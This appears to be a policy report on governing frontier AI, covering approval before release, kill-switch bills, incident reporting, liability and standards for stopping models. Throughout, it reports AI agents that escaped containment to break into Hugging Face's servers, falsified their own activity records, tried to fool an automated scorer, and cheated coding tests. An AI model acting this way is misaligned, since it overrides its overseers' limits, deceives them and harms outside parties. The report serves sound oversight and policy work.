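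This is nearly the reverse of aircraft certification, because the government would have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the company could release it in the meantime. An order issued a week after an open-weight model's release would be almost useless.

Bullock predicts that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER's July text addresses this by making verifiers answerable for the models they verify. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, even to the clients who pay their fees.

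The draft would also override the state frontier laws and, unlike FRONTIER, would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, says a law that overrides state rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

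Some of the criticism applies to other bills too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* emphasises that the draft applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, but FRONTIER and the state laws use almost the same threshold. Hashim also considers Anthropic's draft better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

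The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone. The reports about CAISSI suggest developers have some reason to worry about political pressure. But requiring a full court case before any action is a poor solution when a model may already be doing harm. A better one would let the department issue a short-term order first, then require it to justify the order quickly before a judge.

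Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would change it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised revision.

### Delay

AI companies now release models faster than most regulators make decisions. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If companies had to submit models for review 45 days before release, Google DeepMind would have had to submit Neon by 4 October and Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out on 28 October, by 13 September. Reviewers would have had both models at the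 same time for more than three weeks.

Google's four releases in seven weeks average one about every 16 days. If each review took 45 days, about three models would be under review at once. If the authority could review only one at a time, it would need 180 days for all four. If it could review them in parallel, Google could still release a model every 16 days, but each would come out up to 45 days later. The delay could be shorter if Google ran its own final tests during the review.

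A queue for review does more damage than the length of the review window. An authority could shorten the queue by giving a full review to the first model in a family and a shorter one to versions that differ only in size or price. The 737 MAX shows the risk of a shorter review, so the developer would have to list every change and let outsiders check that nothing important was missing. Security fixes should be exempt, since a 45-day wait could leave users with a flaw that attackers already know about.

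A wait also has a drawback when the new model is safer than the one it replaces, or when hospitals and security teams could benefit from it. Warner's 21-day period would reduce this drawback but leave little time to investigate a problem that takes weeks to reproduce. The best length depends on how long good tests take, which governments could learn from the voluntary reviews they already conduct.

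### Too few experts

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that release approval will work only as well as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. If five companies released models as often as Google did that autumn, about 14 would be under review at once. With ten specialists on each, the government would need about 140 people whose skills AI companies pay far more for than the civil service does.

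The FRONTIER Act would rely on private specialist firms instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* supports this because these firms have more capacity and compete with one another, while the Commerce Department would concentrate on licensing them and on emergencies. But there are already few independent auditors, and officials need considerable expertise of their own to recognise a poor verifier.

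The Institute for Security and Technology points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. This is a good argument for SAFE's approach, in which evaluators work inside the company and follow a model as it develops. Schiff (2026) made a similar suggestion in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which called for truly independent monitors within AI companies. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems can do much of the work before the 45 days begin. Congress would need to fund higher salaries for evaluators, which it could do by charging developers a fee.

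### Capture by large firms

Critics of licensing fear that large companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. A full safety assessment might cost a large developer a tiny share of its revenue but use up a start-up's whole budget. FRONTIER's spending and revenue thresholds largely address this concern, since start-ups spend far less than $10 billion on AI. A capability test like the one in Warner's July bill could cover smaller companies, so a law with such a test would need to offer those companies free or subsidised testing.

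Regulators can also become too close to the companies they supervise, and the thresholds don't prevent this. If there are only five or six developers, officials will deal with the same people for years, and many may hope to work for them later. The risk is especially high for evaluators who work inside a company. Rotating them between companies would help, and so would a waiting period before they could take a job with a developer they had examined. The July version of FRONTIER would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the private verifiers remained independent of the industry.

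### Free speech

An approval requirement would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are deeply suspicious of *prior restraint*, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, treating the source code as protected expression. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules. A developer could argue that a model's weights are also a kind of code, or that its answers are speech.

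The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do. An agent that breaks into a company's servers isn't expressing an opinion, even though its instructions consist of text. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its output was protected speech. The developer's free-speech argument is stronger for open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing a file for anyone to read and use.

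Even if the First Amendment applies, it may not rule out release approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing system to decide quickly, put the burden of proof on the censor and provide prompt review by a court. An approval requirement with a fixed deadline, a standard limited to severe physical or economic harm and a fast appeal would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that let officials delay a model indefinitely. A law that required companies to allow testing, but made the government justify to a judge each refusal to allow a release, would be even more likely to survive.

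### An advantage for China

Another objection is that American companies would wait for permission while Chinese competitors moved ahead. An approval rule can cover foreign companies that offer models in the United States, and FRONTIER defines developers to include any that operate in interstate or foreign commerce. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a Chinese open-weight model, because Americans could download a copy from abroad. Since 2023, China has also required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, though these rules mainly concern political content.

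Requiring approval before release would slow American research much less than it would slow sales. A company could keep training its next model during the 45 days and, unless the law covered internal use, could also use the finished one in its own research. The main loss would be up to 45 days of revenue and customer feedback on each model, which could matter in a close commercial race.

The objection is more serious for SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities, which could slow the research itself. If China did not accept similar limits, the United States would give up part of its lead in return for more time to make its own models safe. The value of that trade depends on whether the two governments could agree on limits and check each other's compliance.

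## Shutdown orders, incident reports and liability

Once a model gets past its controls, someone has to stop it, tell the authorities, find out what happened and pay for the damage. The European Commission can already order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market. Congress has passed no law on shutting down AI models. However, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the US government ordered the shutdown of two Anthropic cybersecurity models in June 2026, citing national security. Several bills would give officials explicit power to order shutdowns.

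### The AI Kill Switch Act

California was the first state to try to require that developers be able to shut down their AI models. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" and a safety plan stating when it would do so. Because the duty began before training, it would have applied even to a research model that no customer ever used.

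Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal version on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

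The bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch. The department would publish standards for shutdowns, but they would be voluntary and due three months after the rules. A company that fixed a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not be in violation, even if it found out during an emergency that its switch didn't work, as OpenAI did on 20 September when its automatic shutdown failed. Requiring companies to hold regular drills and report the results would close this gap at little cost.

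To order a slowdown or shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and find that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
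- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A shutdown order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must keep the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. It can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which is nearly four times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $2 billion a year and about a tenth of the daily revenue of one that takes in $70 billion.

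The fourth kind of incident is defined very broadly. A coding agent that cheats to make a customer's software pass its tests is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. A million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags at the rate found in OpenAI's coding replay with GPT-6 Astra. If only a tenth met the definition, the company would have to send the department more than 60 reports a day.

The bill is also too narrow, and may not apply to the Hugging Face incident that lawmakers cite in support of it. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and it covers a company only for technology that it offers to others and that earns at least $500 million a year. OpenAI's research model was never for sale, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a test, although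 the test arguably ended when they entered another company's servers.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the bill, which a single objection can block, and Republican Senator Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan study committee, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

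Kennedy says in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that he sees no appetite among Senate Republicans for acting on AI. The day before the vote, Stanciuc reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026) that members of both parties surveyed by the Associated Press expected no AI bill to move.

Paul's objection is reasonable for a mandate on "advanced AI" in general. The House bill largely resolves it by covering only systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. But a hospital that relies on such a system would still lose it in a shutdown, so the option to fall back on an earlier version matters.

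Leaving the decision to the company is a more serious weakness. OpenAI's staff could have ended the run on 27 June and chose not to. Companies will usually see the evidence before any official does, so they need a duty to stop a run as well as the means to do it, and the government needs the power to act if they don't.

The federal proposals differ on what the government would have to show. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities to address an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would give the Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a court and require an imminent threat, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft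 AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

| Proposal | Who can order a stop | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | The conditions in its own safety plan |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Catastrophic risk is imminent |
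| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | An emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | An imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the more practical kind of trigger, because investigators can often establish from records that a model disabled a monitor, but nobody can establish in a few hours that 50 deaths are imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the federal proposals and California's November recommendations, which would also allow emergency shutdowns. The best trigger for a short stop would be a specific technical event, such as interference with a shutdown command. A longer stop could require evidence of serious danger.

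TJ Marlin, whose company sells AI security software, warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals could steal an official shutdown switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order. Marlin adds that nobody has settled what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. Any shutdown system would need strong checks on who is giving the order, and those checks must be fast enough for a real order to arrive in time.

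### What a shutdown order can reach

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can refuse every request. Even then, the order doesn't undo what the model has already done. Marlin gives the example of an agent that has established itself in a victim's network before its developer stops it.

A developer cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to "shut down" its technology, so on a literal reading no covered company could publish its weights. The final text of SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting a full shutdown to models under the developer's control. That answered part of the open-source community's objection, but it also meant the law would have done nothing about a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

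A thief who has stolen a model's weights won't obey a shutdown order. The bill treats a model copying its own weights to an outside machine as loss of control, but an order to the developer would stop only the original model, not the copy.

Governments could instead direct shutdown orders at the companies that own the computers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who trained or ran models on them. In May 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the UK government switch off data centres as well as AI models in an emergency. Either power could stop a downloaded or stolen copy running in a data centre within the country. It would be more useful against very large models, which need more hardware than most people own, than against small ones. Shutting down a whole data centre would cut off every other service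 there, so an order against one customer's machines is preferable when the operator can identify them.

### What counts as an incident

An authority can't order a shutdown or warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. The reporting rules below differ in how much harm triggers a report and how long the company has to file it.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
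| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
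| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Any of its four kinds of covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER bill, points out that three of the four triggers in the bill's definition require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This makes the definition better for prevention than California's, whose loss-of-control trigger applies only if someone is hurt, even if a model escapes its developer's control completely. The post also notes that the government could still act only on large events, so officials might learn of a small escape and have no power to respond.

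#### Does the Hugging Face incident fit?

The break-in caused no reported injuries, so the incident would have to meet SB 53's deception clause. That clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ..." of that developer. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity records, which fits the clause well. The attempt to fool the automatic scorer fits less well, because a scorer measures performance and doesn't restrict what a model does.

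The clause excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion probably doesn't apply to ExploitGym, because OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to test whether agents would deceive the company.

The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which depends on what the behaviour reveals about future risk. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together without anyone's permission, which is good evidence that a more capable group could do much worse. OpenAI's best counterargument would be that the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, but the incident probably fits as long as at least one of the models involved was above the 10²⁶ threshold. The rule needs too much interpretation for staff who have to decide quickly whether to call the authorities.

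#### When the clock starts

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. If the law had treated the alert of 27 June as the discovery of an incident, California's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline, had its law been in force, would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. If discovery came only on 20 July, when OpenAI informed Hugging Face, both reports would have come too late to prevent the attack.

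OpenAI's incident leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' channel in early July, so the company could plausibly argue for the later date. A deadline that starts when the company decides an incident has occurred also gives it a reason to put off deciding. Lawmakers could instead require a short notice within a day or two of any serious unexplained breach of a control, followed by a fuller report. The European code already works partly this way, with an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

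All four rules require the report to go to a government, but none requires the developer to warn an outsider whose systems its model has entered. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it, and a direct warning would have helped it most.

### Investigating the incident

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and set the limits of their investigation. Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from that work. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts, along with the agents' messages. If they split a thousand transcripts evenly and worked ten hours a day, they would have had about 11 minutes for each one.

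The researchers therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although Sol had taken part in the activity. They received much more complete data only near the end, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said this data greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, which OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined.

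They could also examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The public account of OpenAI's mistakes in those weeks comes from OpenAI itself. The company has been fairly frank about them, but nobody independent has checked that its account is complete.

Air-accident investigation works differently. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel companies to produce evidence. Airlines must report accidents immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, since they know the aircraft best, but the board reaches its own conclusion about the cause. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator, and it publishes its findings so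 that other airlines can learn.

Unlike aviation investigators, who can't repeat a crash, an AI board could put a preserved model back into the same situation thousands of times and change one condition at a time. This could show, for example, whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable. METR and Redwood couldn't run such tests because they lacked access to the main model. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring companies to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order and by letting Homeland Security demand documents and testimony. But the department would be investigating an emergency it had managed itself, and the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from public records laws.

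A board that investigates AI incidents would have to work faster than aviation investigators, who often take a year or more, because a developer may replace the model several times in that period. A preliminary report within 30 days, which international aviation rules call for, would be more useful to other developers than a complete one a year later.

### Proving a claim

Liability applies to models of any size, released or not, so it avoids the gaps in coverage that weaken most of the other tools. It also gives companies a reason to take precautions that no legislator has thought of.

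Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence, because OpenAI has published its own account of missed warnings and monitors that weren't running. Other victims may not learn whose model was responsible. The defendant will usually hold the records, and the model may have altered them.

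Liability also depends on the kind of loss, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered, would have a stronger claim than a business that lost a day's work because it couldn't reach Hugging Face's site.

OpenAI already faces a class action, and Florida's attorney general has also gone to court. A class action lets many people with small losses share the cost of one case. But since the Supreme Court decided *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), every class member seeking damages in federal court must have suffered concrete harm, and fear of what a model might do next is not enough. State attorneys general can often ask a court to order a company to change its conduct without first assembling a group of victims, so they are better placed to act after a near miss.

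SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this means victims need not prove carelessness, it would remove the hardest part of many cases. Hugging Face, for example, would only have to show that OpenAI's models broke in and how much the break-in cost. The rule would also give careful companies a reason to look for safer methods, because good intentions and standard precautions would no longer protect them. Disputes would shift to the meaning of "unintended". A developer might say that its model did what a user asked, while the user might say that the model went far beyond the request. Congress would also have to decide who pays when someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

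### Damage too large to pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its expected cost is $50 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, although it would prevent five times that amount in expected damage.

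The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make up the difference by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that companies can afford. In this example, the missing deterrence is $950 million a year. If the developer caused ten small incidents a year, courts would have to award an extra $95 million for each. This would work well if the precautions that prevent small escapes also prevent large ones, which seems likely for network barriers and monitoring.

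American courts would struggle to award that much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A victim that lost $1 million could therefore expect at most about $9 million in punitive damages. Congress could get closer to the right amount with fines based on the danger that an incident revealed. FRONTIER's July version has fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a fine for one violation would come near $95 million only if the violation lasted about three months.

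Large liabilities can also make companies less willing to report incidents or cooperate with investigators. Aviation law partly addresses this by barring the safety board's conclusions from damages lawsuits, while leaving victims free to prove the facts in other ways. An AI investigation board would need a similar rule.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money was available to pay for damage. American nuclear operators each carry private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion, which is less than 2% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. But a similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care whether other developers' controls work, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

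## Technical standards: who writes them and what they cover

Laws, audits and lawsuits about AI controls rely on words such as "adequate" and "reasonable", which people can interpret differently. A *technical standard* is a published document that gives such words a precise meaning agreed on by experts. It may define terms, describe how to measure something, or set a level that a product or company must reach.

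A law might require developers to be able to shut down their models, and might fine those who can't. A standard would define "shut down", set a time limit and describe how to measure the delay. A test would measure that delay on one system. OpenAI's 35-second halt is a company policy, since OpenAI chose the figure and can change it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court gives the standard legal weight.

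A *management standard* covers a company's procedures, such as who is responsible for each risk and how often managers review it. A *test standard* describes how to find out whether a control works. A company can fully meet a management standard and still have a sandbox that an AI system can escape. Most AI standards so far are management standards.

### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, though many of the experts who draft its standards work for companies.

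Suppose a national body proposes a standard on stopping AI agents. Under ISO's published rules, the committee's members have three months to vote. A simple majority of the participating members must approve the proposal, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft, which the committee revises before a formal vote. To pass that vote, according to an ISO planning guide, the draft needs yes votes from two thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 40 national bodies take part and all of them vote yes or no, 11 can block the standard. A second vote on the final text usually follows.

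The default schedule allows three years and the accelerated schedule allows two, so the standard would probably appear in 2029 or 2030. A standard based on a particular benchmark would be useless by then, but a limit on how long a stop may take would stay useful for much longer. Other standards bodies have their own rules, but the AI Standards Hub, a British project, finds the same six broad stages in all of them.

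### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The European Union has the most formal method. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a *harmonised standard*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

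A legislature can also refer to a standard in a statute, as many American building codes do for electrical wiring. California's SB 53 does this loosely, since a developer's safety framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but the company decides which ones. If a statute names a particular edition, the law stays the same when the standard improves, while a reference to the latest edition lets an unelected committee change what the law requires.

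Governments can require a standard in their purchasing contracts without passing a law. Brundage and colleagues want public contracts to require audits of frontier AI, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. This affects only companies that want the contract, and the contract would have to cover the whole company to include research models that the government isn't buying.

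Even voluntary standards can matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American judges often look at customs and standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A victim could cite a standard that the developer ignored. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't carry one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that met a weak industry standard could still be negligent if it didn't use a monitor it already had.

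### What exists for frontier models

#### ISO and IEC

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers how organizations manage AI. A company can get a certificate by showing that it has policies, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. The company must also plan how it will monitor its AI systems, but the standard doesn't set a minimum detection rate for the monitors.

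A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers testing. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) presents it as a companion to 42001 (SGS sells certification, so it has an interest in both). Part 2 (ISO, 2025), published in November 2025, applies an older family of software-testing standards to AI and has testers choose their methods according to the risks. Part 3 (ISO, 2026), issued as a final draft, gives guidance on formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation.

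Two parts still in development deal more closely with circumvention. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO registered the project in April 2025 and describes it as technology-agnostic guidance, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for a sandbox. According to ISO, Part 8 covers the quality and safety of generative systems that take text and return text. That description fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs programs on other people's servers.

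#### CEN and CENELEC

The European standards are late, and they mostly do not address AI systems that can get around their controls. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on the law's timetable, the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on *high-risk* AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. As the delay grew, the Commission told Euronews (2025) that it might offer companies temporary guidance instead.

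CEN and CENELEC (2025) then agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. It gained legal status in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month.

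One of the missing standards, on human oversight, could be useful here. The Commission has requested it, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. But the standard will be for high-risk systems, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission refers providers of those models to the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

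#### NIST and CAISSI

In October, CAISSI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the most relevant document so far with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. The administration had already told NIST and CAISSI, in its AI Action Plan, to help bring AI into standards for incident response, as *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) noted in May.

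NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to restrict agents' network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. It recommends having both people and AI systems attack a control before using it, running drills, checking that monitors work, and verifying containment again before restarting agents after an incident. It also recommends contacting affected outsiders, which none of the main reporting laws requires.

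The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

The document's definitions may prove as useful as its advice. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not the actions affect an outsider. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The AI Security Institute's accident in July would probably count as a control incident because the definition includes implicit limits, even though the institute had never told its agents to leave outsiders alone. California's reporting rule would be easier to apply if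 it used a similar definition.

The practices cover what to test more than how to test it. One is to have mechanisms to "rapidly" block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, but it includes no time limit. The agencies leave a scale for incident severity to future work.

Other federal projects measure the models more than the controls. NIST's new evaluation platform grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It still hadn't released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't use the framework to judge a company.

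#### Joint work by developers

Companies have negotiated common expectations mainly through the government. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in July about the conditions for releasing advanced models. Under the White House accord, each company writes its own minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, so six companies could each define a working stop differently.

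| Document | Status in late 2026 | Tests of containment, shutdown or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | None; management procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42119, parts 2 and 3 | Part 2 published, part 3 in final draft | General methods that testers could apply to controls |
| ISO/IEC 42119, parts 7 and 8 | In development | General methods for red teaming and for assessing text systems |
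| EN 18286 | In force for high-risk systems | None; management procedures |
| Other EU standards | In development | Possibly a stop function, for high-risk systems only |
| CAISSI, NSA and CISA practices | Published in October 2026, voluntary | Recommends testing controls and monitors, and running drills |
| Company standards under the accord | Due in January 2027 | Each company decides |

### Making "the system can be stopped" testable

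Several proposed laws would require that a developer be able to stop its model. Two engineers could meet that requirement by building very different things, so a usable standard would have to settle at least the points below. The figures are examples, and a committee would need to justify its own.

| Point to settle | Example of a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every job that runs the model on computers the developer owns or rents, including research and tests |
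| Meaning of "stopped" | The model produces no more output, every program it started has ended, and any passwords it held no longer work |
| Time limit | 60 seconds from the order to stop, and 30 minutes from the violation |
| Test conditions | As many agents as the developer ever runs at once, halfway through a task, without the model's cooperation; in some trials, with the main stop system switched off |
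| Number of trials | 299 stops with none over 60 seconds, or 473 with at most one; also a surprise drill every three months |
| Evidence | Times and logs from a machine the agents can't write to, and a record of every trial, including abandoned ones |
| Retest | After any failure, after a change to the stop system or the network, and before a more capable model runs on it |

A standard's scope matters most, because a standard that covered only public products would not have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Downloaded copies of open-weight models have to remain outside its scope.

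The time limit needs two parts because most of the delay may come before anyone gives an order. OpenAI's run of 20 September would have missed the 30-minute limit by more than two hours, but an auditor who checked only the alert procedure could still have passed the company.

A limit in seconds also treats large and small runs alike, so the standard could instead limit the number of actions agents take before the developer stops them. If each agent acts once every ten seconds, a cap of 1,000 actions would give the developer one second to stop 10,000 agents. A developer that couldn't stop them that quickly would have to run fewer at once.

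The number of trials depends on how much time and effort each one takes. If all 299 technical stops succeed and they cover different tasks and computing clusters, they are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A developer can automate them with harmless tasks, and at five minutes each they would take about 25 hours.

Surprise drills can't offer the same assurance. A company that tried to run 299 in a year would hold nearly six a week, and its staff would soon expect them. Four successful drills a year show only that the failure rate is probably below 53%. Drills are still worth doing because even one can reveal a fault, such as nobody on the night shift having permission to stop a run. A standard should therefore treat drills as a way to find faults and require staff to fix the ones they find.

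### Measurement and speed

Stopping an AI system is one of the easier controls to standardise, because testers can measure most of it by timing. There is no agreed way to measure whether a monitor will catch a model that is trying to evade it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) finds a similar lack of standard metrics across AI auditing. If a standards committee fixed a poor measure too early, companies might train their models to score well on it.

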